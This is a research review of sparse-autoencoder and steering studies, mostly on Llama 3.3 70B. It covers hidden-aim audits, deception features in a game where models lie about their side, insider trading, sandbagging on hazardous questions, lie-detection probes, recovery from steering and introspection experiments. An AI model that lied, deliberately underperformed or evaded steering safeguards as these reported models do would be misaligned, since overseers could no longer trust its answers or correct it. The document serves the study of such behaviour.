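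Sparse autoencoders consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but by less than the best black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Starting the model's answer for it and having it write the user's next message worked best. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, features related to women were active while the model trained on female users refused to say what it knew about the user's gender.

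Only the coded-instruction result comes from Llama 3.3 70B, presumably with Goodfire's dictionary. It tests something different from an audit for a hidden aim, because the secret is in the prompt, written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The original Llama could already decode some Base64, so features for the instruction might be active even without the new training. The results for the word and the user's gender are closer to finding something a model learned in training, but they come from Gemma.

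The positive results here are compatible with AuditBench. Guessing one of two genders from a short list of features is much easier than finding an unknown behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues also gave the features directly to the auditor, so it didn't have to plan an investigation or decide when to use the tool.

### How far the results generalise

Several limits of the Llama studies probably make sparse autoencoders look worse than they could be. Goodfire's dictionary covers only layer 50, while AuditBench's activation oracles and steering used layer 40, so some of the difference between the tools' results may be due to the layer. The persona features that worked best for steering Llama 3.1 8B were also much earlier in the model. The same may not be true for detection, but auditors can't check this with a dictionary for only one layer.

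The dictionary is also about one-sixteenth the size of the one in which Marks and colleagues ranked features for the altered Claude, and Goodfire made it for the original Llama. AuditBench also used a small investigator model and a fixed list of features, so it tested one low-compute way of using a sparse autoencoder. AuditBench concludes that how researchers set up a tool for the agent matters as much as the underlying method, and suggests that the setup may matter less as agents become more capable. Better agents would probably also get more out of chat and the black-box tools.

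Narrow fine-tuning can make flaws easier to find. All of these models learned their flaws from data made for that purpose, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training might be harder to find with a sparse autoencoder. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in the Gemma models by adding at least ten times as many unrelated chats to the training data.

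The way the researchers implanted the flaws also favours black-box tools. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on AuditBench's easier document-trained models and 82.6% on the harder ones. These models had learned from documents describing their own behaviour, so letting them write freely is a good way to reveal it. The gains were modest on the models trained on conversations and largely disappeared on the harder versions of those models.

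Results for every method were least encouraging on those harder conversation-trained models. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real flaws are more like the ones in these models than the ones learned from documents, the black-box tools' large lead over sparse autoencoders may mostly disappear, because none of the tools would find much.

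## Features labelled as deception in Llama 3.3 70B

In 2025 two groups steered the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B with features that Goodfire's dictionary labels as deception. In one study, Llama kept lying however the researchers adjusted the features. In the other, similar features strongly affected whether Llama claimed to be conscious. Both groups used a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It was presumably the same feature, since both groups worked through Goodfire's hosted service.

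### Lying about being a snail

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test based on Secret Hitler, a party game in which one player must hide that they lead the minority side. The model plays that leader and reads an invented record of the first five rounds. In the sixth, two players ask which side it is on, and it has to give a speech. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and it would probably lose if it answered honestly.

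All 38 models in the study lied at least once, although the researchers ran only 2 to 30 games with each. They put Llama 3.3 70B in a group of models that lied 90–100% of the time.

For the steering experiment, the researchers replaced the political parties with snails and slugs. Llama led the slugs, so it lied if it claimed to be a snail. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, dishonesty, identity, scheming and hidden agendas, and tested them at −1 and +1, the ends of Goodfire's scale. Turning down a deception feature never produced an honest answer. With the "tactical deception" feature, Llama lied at both ends. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning bananas, so the steering itself worked.

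An appendix lists some exceptions:

- Turning three features all the way down at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly garbled the text.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

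The confession somewhat weakens the case for choosing features by label, since nobody looking for an honesty control would try a feature labelled as articles and linking words.

DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many answers they collected for each feature and strength. If they collected only one, they would have had an even chance of missing a feature that made Llama honest half the time. They had no computing budget and relied on free services and their own subscriptions. They call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that how a model behaves when told to win ruthlessly is weak evidence of whether it would lie unprompted.

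They also report that deception features rarely activate while a model lies, but the features they name are from Google's dictionary for Gemma 2. In that model, a feature for secrecy activated reliably, while four features for deception, falsehoods and misinformation stayed inactive in most of the lies. They don't give results for individual features in Llama.

The paper confusingly calls Goodfire's dictionary "LlamaScope", but its steering results don't apply to OpenMOSS's Llama Scope, which Ronge and colleagues used.

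### Insider trading

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted Llama to trade shares on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but didn't make it, and refusals. For each feature they calculated

$$\left|\,\bar f_{\text{trade}} - \bar f_{\text{refusal}}\right|$$

the gap between its average activation in the two main groups. On two-dimensional plots of the activations, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters, with both the 70B dictionary and Goodfire's smaller one for Llama 3.1 8B.

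DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the activations as a whole contain useful information even where individual labels fail. They may be right, but this experiment provides little evidence about deception, because making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The most discriminating features in the 8B dictionary have labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which describe the subject matter. The prompts also differed in wording, so the clusters may partly reflect which prompts tended to produce trades. The researchers didn't test whether the features could predict the response to a new prompt.

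The dictionary may also not match the model. The reference list identifies the 70B model as a compressed version of Llama 3.1, but Goodfire trained the dictionary on Llama 3.3.

### Claims of being conscious

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) examines whether language models are role-playing when they say they have experiences. If they are, strengthening features for role-play and deception should make such claims more common.

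They first gave Llama a prompt telling it to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input. After Llama had responded, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer honestly. They steered with one feature at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. On the project's website, Berg and colleagues give the share of answers that claimed consciousness for six features:

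| Label of the feature | −0.6 | Unsteered | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
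| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Average | 85% | 30% | 10% |

Suppressing the features made claims of consciousness more common and amplifying them made such claims rarer, which was the opposite of the role-play prediction.

Each setting has only ten answers, but the pattern holds across strengths. For the "tactical deception" feature, Llama claimed to be conscious in 26 of 40 answers at strengths from −0.6 to −0.3, and in 4 of 40 from +0.3 to +0.6. The unsteered rate is less certain. It is exactly 30% for every feature, which suggests that the same ten answers appear six times. With three claims in ten answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The increase from suppression is large enough to hold despite that uncertainty, but the decrease from amplification may not be.

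Berg and colleagues also steered with two to four features at once, chosen at random from their set. Llama generated a claim to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed (−0.6 to −0.4), and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified (+0.4 to +0.6).

They ran three kinds of check:

- **Other opening prompts.** They replaced the self-focus prompt with one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, or no opening prompt at all. Llama never reported an experience in 20 trials of each, with the features either suppressed or amplified.
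- **Factual questions.** They steered Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.
- **Content that safety training discourages.** They tried violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, 20 of each. With the features suppressed, harmfulness ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. With them amplified, toxicity rose to 2.05 and political bias to 1.90.

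Berg and colleagues suggest that the results, taken at face value, imply that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, though they don't claim that Llama is conscious. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and describes Llama with the features suppressed as "at its least deceptive", a description that depends on the features' labels being accurate.

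### Different strengths and starting points

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested only steering strengths of −1 and +1, which are outside the range that Berg and colleagues chose for its stability. Steering at +1 probably made the model's output somewhat worse. Llama got many facts wrong at that strength in Goodfire's pirate example, and steering with one of DeLeeuw and colleagues' deception features produced incoherent text.

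The lies at −1 are harder to explain this way. If a strength of −0.6 makes Llama more honest, −1 would have to undo that effect while leaving the text readable. Goodfire saw a reversal like that in DeepSeek R1, but not in the Llama models it had steered before. Still, a few games at −0.3 to −0.6 would be enough to settle the question.

A more likely reason for the different results is how firmly Llama was already committed to its answer. Suppressing "tactical deception" raised claims of consciousness from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by

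$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} \approx 5.4$$

If Llama lied in 99% of unsteered snail games, and suppressing the feature also multiplied the odds of honesty by 5.4, it would still lie in about 95% of steered games. Someone reading a few answers would probably see only lies. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an effect that is obvious at a starting rate of 30% can be almost invisible at 99%.

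A sparse autoencoder's features are never negative on their own, so suppressing one by setting it to −0.6 does more than switch it off. It pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction, even if the feature was already inactive. Neither study reports whether its features were active before steering. If "tactical deception" was inactive while Llama claimed to be a snail, the feature wasn't causing the lie. It would be useful in both experiments to record each feature's normal activation and then set the feature to exactly zero.

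### Deception as a subject

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, so a feature labelled "tactical deception" may respond to spy stories and discussions of military strategy without being involved when Llama itself says something false. A false statement doesn't have to mention deception.

If the banana and deception features both control a topic, that would explain why the banana feature worked and the deception features didn't. Removing the topic of bananas removes the word "banana", but removing the topic of deception leaves "I am a snail" unchanged. DeLeeuw and colleagues noticed that steering sometimes changed the form of the lie, and suggest that the features may influence how Llama expresses a deception rather than whether it deceives.

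The same idea fits some of the answers in Berg and colleagues' appendix. When the features were amplified, one answer described Llama as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another read, "My words are a fabrication of awareness." Steering seems to have introduced the subject of pretence, and describing Llama's awareness as a pretence means denying that Llama is aware. When the features were suppressed, typical answers were as short as "Yes. I am." On this reading, the labels are roughly right, and the results provide no evidence about what Llama believes.

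Berg and colleagues' best evidence against this reading is TruthfulQA, because most of its questions have nothing to do with pretence. But they don't report Llama's unsteered score. If it was 30%, suppression made Llama more truthful, as they conclude. If it was 44%, suppression had no effect and amplification lowered the score. If it was 60%, both lowered it. Auto Steer's large effect on exam accuracy shows that steering could plausibly harm this model's performance.

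Some labels could also be wrong, given how poorly Goodfire's labels did in Pepper and colleagues' test. Mislabelling is a reasonable explanation for any single feature, but a weaker one for six features with related labels that all moved Llama's answers the same way, unless almost any feature would have done so.

### Would any feature have worked?

Llama has no strong tendency towards either answer after the self-focus prompt, so steering it in any of many directions might make it answer "yes". Berg and colleagues don't report steering with unrelated features, so this is hard to rule out.

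A study of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, shows why the comparison matters. For *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging*, the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered with 15 features from Goodfire's dictionary at ±0.5 and ±1, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

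$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

Steering with features related to sandbagging and to being tested recovered more accuracy overall than steering with unrelated ones. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Part of the reason may be that deliberately wrong answers are easy to disrupt. If steering only made Llama choose at random among four options, accuracy would rise to 25% and the recovery would be 22%. The researchers call their results ambiguous and note that adding random noise had worked better in earlier studies.

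Suppression might also make Llama more likely to say "yes" to any question. Llama never reported an experience after the three control prompts, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 56. If the chance of a "yes" after a control prompt was originally 1 in 10,000, the same multiplication would raise it to about 0.6%, and 60 answers would most likely still include no "yes".

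One could test whether the features control honesty by keeping the self-focus prompt and asking Llama questions with known answers, such as whether it has a body or can process text. If the features do control honesty, true answers should become more common whether they are "yes" or "no". A general tendency to agree would make "yes" answers more common, including false ones.

### Are the denials lies?

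In the main reply to Berg and colleagues, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked several open-weight models roughly 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They then used classifiers trained on the models' activations to check whether the answers were truthful.

Kaiser and Enderby trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A classifier could do well on these by predicting the model's answer, which would not help detect lies. They therefore added versions in which the system prompt told the model always to answer "yes" or always to answer "no", so that its answers were often false.

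Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23 for questions about itself and 0.96 for questions about humans. Kaiser and Enderby's most accurate classifier gave 0.21 and 0.98. They found no clear evidence in any of the models that the denials were untruthful.

One result suggests some caution about the classifier. On questions about senses other than sight, such as smell and touch, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 0.58 and the classifier gave 0.55, although Llama has no such senses. Kaiser and Enderby suspect that models sometimes take "you" to mean the user, because the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3 32B, shows that mistake. If so, the classifier may be right about the question as the model understood it. But an answer that agrees with the classifier isn't necessarily an accurate self-report.

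They offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Berg and colleagues. The "deception" features may track compliance with the training that turned Llama into a chat assistant, in which case suppressing them would give Llama a different belief about itself instead of exposing a hidden one. Or the self-focus prompt may put the model into a state that ordinary questions don't. If Llama's usual denials were lies that these features produce, suppressing the features should also have exposed at least some of those lies under the control prompts, but it never did.

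Kaiser and Enderby plan to apply their classifiers after the self-focus prompt, which would be more informative than either study alone. No independent group seems to have published a direct repeat of either steering experiment. Goodfire has closed its hosted service, so anyone who tries will need to run the downloaded dictionary.

### The honesty features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The closest comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet is Anthropic's forgotten-word test, in which strengthening a feature for openness and honesty made the model answer accurately. Both Llama studies weakened deception features, but neither reports strengthening honesty features. Weakening one may not have the same effect as strengthening the other, because they are separate features with different directions.

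Anthropic's test also has a known honest answer, but nobody can check whether "Yes. I am" is the honest answer to Berg and colleagues' question. The truth is known in the snail game, but the prompt gives Llama a strong reason to lie, and Claude had no comparable reason in Anthropic's test. So the Llama results don't contradict Anthropic's.

Repeating the snail game with honesty features strengthened would be a fairer test. It would need a control in which Llama really is a snail, to catch false confessions like those in AuditBench.

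### Classifiers trained on examples of lies

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on honest and dishonest answers instead of searching for a feature with the right label. The probe can use either the model's raw activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared both kinds of probe on Gemma 2 27B, using a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features.

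The probes were trained on 1,000 examples from a dataset of invented, exaggerated and incomplete answers, then tested on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. The two right-hand columns give results for probes trained on part of the same test set, after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

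| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Features | Raw, same test set | Features, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

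Sparse autoencoder features made little difference, while the choice of training examples mattered much more. Probes trained on one kind of lie mostly failed on the others. Scores below 0.5 mean a probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues note an even more extreme result from an earlier benchmark, in which a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's raw activations scored 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge. If a model represents different kinds of lies this differently, a single feature labelled "deception" is unlikely to cover them all.

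In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on honest answers from the average on answers where the model had chosen to deceive. Used as a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, this direction separated honest from deceptive answers within each scenario with an AUROC of 0.92. Steering models with it also made them more truthful, even when the prompt ordered them to keep lying.

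A direction that detects lies can't always be used to prevent them. *Rift*, a 2026 study, reports a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers with a score of 0.93 across several models. But subtracting it from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, while the model lied failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts. Glover reports that steering became more reliable in larger models, which might explain the difference.

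Glover's result makes it more likely that steering can stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying under instructions. A useful test would compare his direction with Goodfire's "tactical deception" feature in the snail game, with at least a hundred answers for each. If his direction alone produced honest answers, the problem would be the choice of feature. A low similarity between the two directions would then suggest that the labelled feature represents something other than Llama's own lies.

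## Llama 3.3 70B recovering from steering

McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two also co-wrote the study of Llama's claims to be conscious.

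As with R1, such recoveries could undermine steering used for safety. They also mean that a test on short outputs can overstate how well a feature controls a model.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, all five models in the study answered them well, with average scores between 88 and 92 out of 100. The steered runs had four steps:

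1. The researchers picked a feature at random, after excluding the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to the question. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract features. They kept topics like "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions", which are easy to recognise as out of place.
2. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt.
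3. They added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token the model wrote.
4. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into separate attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of responses. In about half of these, or 3.8% of all responses (about 185), the last attempt scored higher than the first. Any improvement counted. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in under 1%.

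None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so Llama wasn't already in the habit of correcting itself on these questions. The choice of judge doesn't explain the result either, since four other judging models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B first. Judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt.

The measure misses cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judging prompt to catch these cases, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to responses that the prompt had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. The smaller models may therefore recover more often than measured.

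### Probability and body positions

*Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an AE Studio essay by Hodgeson (2026), describes an example in which the researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for human body positions. The answer began with "There are several ways to calculate probability" but then organised the explanation around standing, sitting and lying. The judge gave this attempt a score of 0.

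Llama then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a more relevant explanation, which scored 75. The new explanation still included Snell's law, which describes how light bends and has nothing to do with calculating probability. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the continuing steering. Snell's law has no obvious connection to body positions either, so the steering may have disrupted the answer more generally.

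### Layer 50 features at layer 33

Goodfire trained its dictionary at layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues added the directions at layer 33, where they got better results. This can work because all layers share the residual stream, so a direction may keep much of its meaning across layers, as the body-positions feature clearly did. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing results could have biased the study towards finding recoveries.

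To check whether the effect depended on the dictionary, they made new directions without one. They recorded Llama's activations at layer 33 for the titles of random Wikipedia articles and subtracted the average. Steering with these directions led to recovery in about ten of 278 responses (3.6%). With so few recoveries, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 6.5%, but the result still makes it unlikely that recovery is a side effect of Goodfire's dictionary or of using its directions at the wrong layer.

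The choice of layer also makes the models harder to compare. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation to correct the disturbance, and Llama 3.3 70B had by far the most layers remaining after the steered one.

| Model | Steered layer | Layers after it | Responses | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 47 | 4,877 | 3.8% |
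| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 24 | 4,914 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 16 | 4,668 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 13 | 4,512 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 10 | 4,948 | under 1% |

The effect of size can't be separated from the effects of architecture and training here. The Gemma models differ from Llama in both, and Llama 3.3 70B had different chat training from Llama 3.1 8B. Testing Llama 3.1 70B would help, because it has the same size and architecture as Llama 3.3 70B. If it rarely recovered, the newer model's training would probably explain the difference. The test wouldn't need a new dictionary if it used the Wikipedia method.

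### What triggers a restart

Llama could be reacting to the steering itself or just to the off-topic text it has already written. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama continue them without steering. Llama restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in 2–3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

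So off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, which means restarts can be explained without assuming that Llama detects the steering. The experiment doesn't rule out such detection, but it shows that steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

A second control looked at what happens after the restart. Once Llama has written a few relevant sentences, they could be enough to keep the rest of the answer on topic. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text for 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score:

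- With no earlier text to build on, the average score was 8.7.
- After a relevant opening written without steering, about as long as the text that had followed the restart, it was 30.4.
- The text that Llama had actually written after restarting scored 54.5.

Relevant context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or an internal process that resists the steering.

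Selection could also be a simpler explanation. The 447 cases are in the sample because their later attempts scored better than their first ones, while the continuations in the other two groups didn't have to meet that condition. Selecting successes raises the average even if nothing inside the model resists steering. A fairer comparison would generate many new steered continuations from each restart phrase and score all of them, including the failures.

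Prompting has a larger effect than any of these. When the researchers told Llama to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. Developers who use steering as a safeguard would need to check whether users can weaken it with a similar instruction. The results don't settle this, because the researchers steered Llama only towards irrelevant topics, not towards honesty or refusal.

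### Switching off 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also used the dictionary to look for the cause of the restarts. They used Goodfire's since-retired API to compare Llama's normal answers when paired with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activation differed. They switched these features off during steering, and later repeated the experiment with 20 new questions.

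| Questions | Features switched off | Responses | Restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | none | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38 | the 26 | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | 26 random ones | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New 20 | none | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New 20 | the 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| New 20 | 18 of the 26 | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| New 20 | the other 8 | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

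On the original questions, the recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 recoveries to 137, which is unlikely to be chance. The random features were about as active as the 26 features, so switching off active features in general doesn't explain the fall. The quality of Llama's first attempts hardly changed.

The new questions were meant to test whether the 26 features matter beyond the questions used to find them. The paper describes a 30–45% reduction, but that range fits only the two subsets. Switching off all 26 reduced the recovery rate by 24%, from about twelve recoveries to nine. A difference of three responses is too small to show whether the features matter for other questions.

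The features' function is also unclear. Eighteen of the 26 were more active when the answer didn't match the question, and the other eight were less active. Their labels range from hesitation and uncertainty markers to "Document structure and formatting tokens". Some may help Llama write phrases like "wait", in which case switching them off would make restarts rarer without affecting how well Llama recognises a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues avoid calling them off-topic detectors. Most recoveries still occurred without them, so the features found with the dictionary are at most part of the cause.

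### Is it the same effect as in R1?

Goodfire had already seen R1 return to its original behaviour under strong steering, and suggested that training a model to reason might encourage this. Llama 3.3 70B also recovers but is not a reasoning model, so a model can recover from steering without that training. The two models may still recover for different reasons.

Llama changes course within a single response, after it has visibly gone wrong. For R1, Goodfire compared separate responses at different steering strengths and didn't describe the model saying it had made a mistake. The example feature for R1, "Answer Quickly", also changed how long R1 thought rather than the subject, so it would have had no off-topic text to react to.

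The effects also occur at different strengths. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama and found that recoveries peaked slightly below their usual setting, while stronger steering made the text repetitive. At the peak, Llama recovered in only 1.0% of about 226 responses, or roughly two, so the peak's exact position is uncertain. But if Llama behaved like R1, its answers should have become normal again at higher strengths before breaking down, and the researchers report no such pattern. Averaging over many features could hide such a pattern in a few of them.

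Reasoning training may still make recovery more common. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to calculate a direction for backtracking. Adding it caused backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model, but not in the base model itself. So reasoning training can change how a model responds to a direction it already represents.

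McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B would allow a closer comparison because it adds R1-style reasoning to the same model. Reasoning models often write "wait" without any steering, so researchers would have to subtract that unsteered rate before comparing the two models.

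### Can a model report that it is being steered?

Llama's restarts come after off-topic text, so they can't show whether a model has any information about the steering itself. In an experiment first published in October 2025, Anthropic tested this on Claude by asking about the steering before it could affect the text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. To make a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. A trial succeeded only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the word, named the right concept and stayed coherent.

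Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injecting the same directions didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

Lindsey and the groups that repeated the test on open models all injected directions calculated from differences in activations, not sparse autoencoder features. The results therefore concern steering in general. Only one of the studies used dictionaries, and it did so to analyse what happened inside the model.

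An independent researcher tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes in 400 trials. The researcher used a compressed version of the model and tested only two concepts, love and all caps. They concentrated on layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through, the depth at which the test had worked best on Claude. Checks at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability came from Anthropic's own training.

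That conclusion now looks wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B. With injections at layer 30, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent responses and named the right concept in 12.9%. It reported no injections in 50 trials without one. The detection rate was 4.3% at layer 70, and at layer 80 Llama named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent responses. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes at most, so the earlier attempt probably failed because it used too late a layer.

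The raw detection rates in the successful repeat overstate the effect. Wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept, and three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple". Steering also made Qwen more willing to accept other strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of responses that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at the same layer, so some of the effect remains.

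In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the transcoder dictionaries from Google's Gemma Scope 2 to look for the cause in Gemma 3 27B. They found features that normally push the model towards answering "no" and that weaken during an injection. When they reset up to 200 of these features to their normal values during injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The work involved Anthropic staff, including Lindsey, so it isn't independent of the original result.

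They also traced when the ability appears during the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer published versions from each stage. The base version often reported injections that hadn't happened. The model began to distinguish between injection and no injection only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers other than Anthropic also use this kind of chat training, which fits the positive results on Llama and Qwen.

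A model may be able to report an injection by detecting only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition without steering, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B often described this as an injected thought. Even when it could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer, it distinguished prompting from steering no better than chance.

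Naming the concept is also weak evidence, because steering any model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread". *Did I See It or Think It?*, a November 2026 study of models that also process images, tested for this by asking for the first word that came to mind. It found that, among the models that followed this instruction, only Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when asked for the first word.

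In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied steering only while the models processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then switched it off and asked the models about it. They measured the probability of "yes" rather than collecting full answers. Llama 3.3 70B distinguished steered from unsteered exchanges with 75.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After reading a document arguing that such introspection is possible, it scored only 37.9%, while the same document greatly helped a smaller Qwen model.

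The wording was identical with and without steering, so Llama 3.3 70B must carry some information about the steering that isn't in the text. It is unknown whether that information contributes to the model's restarts, but McKenzie and colleagues' unsteered control shows that restarts can happen without it.
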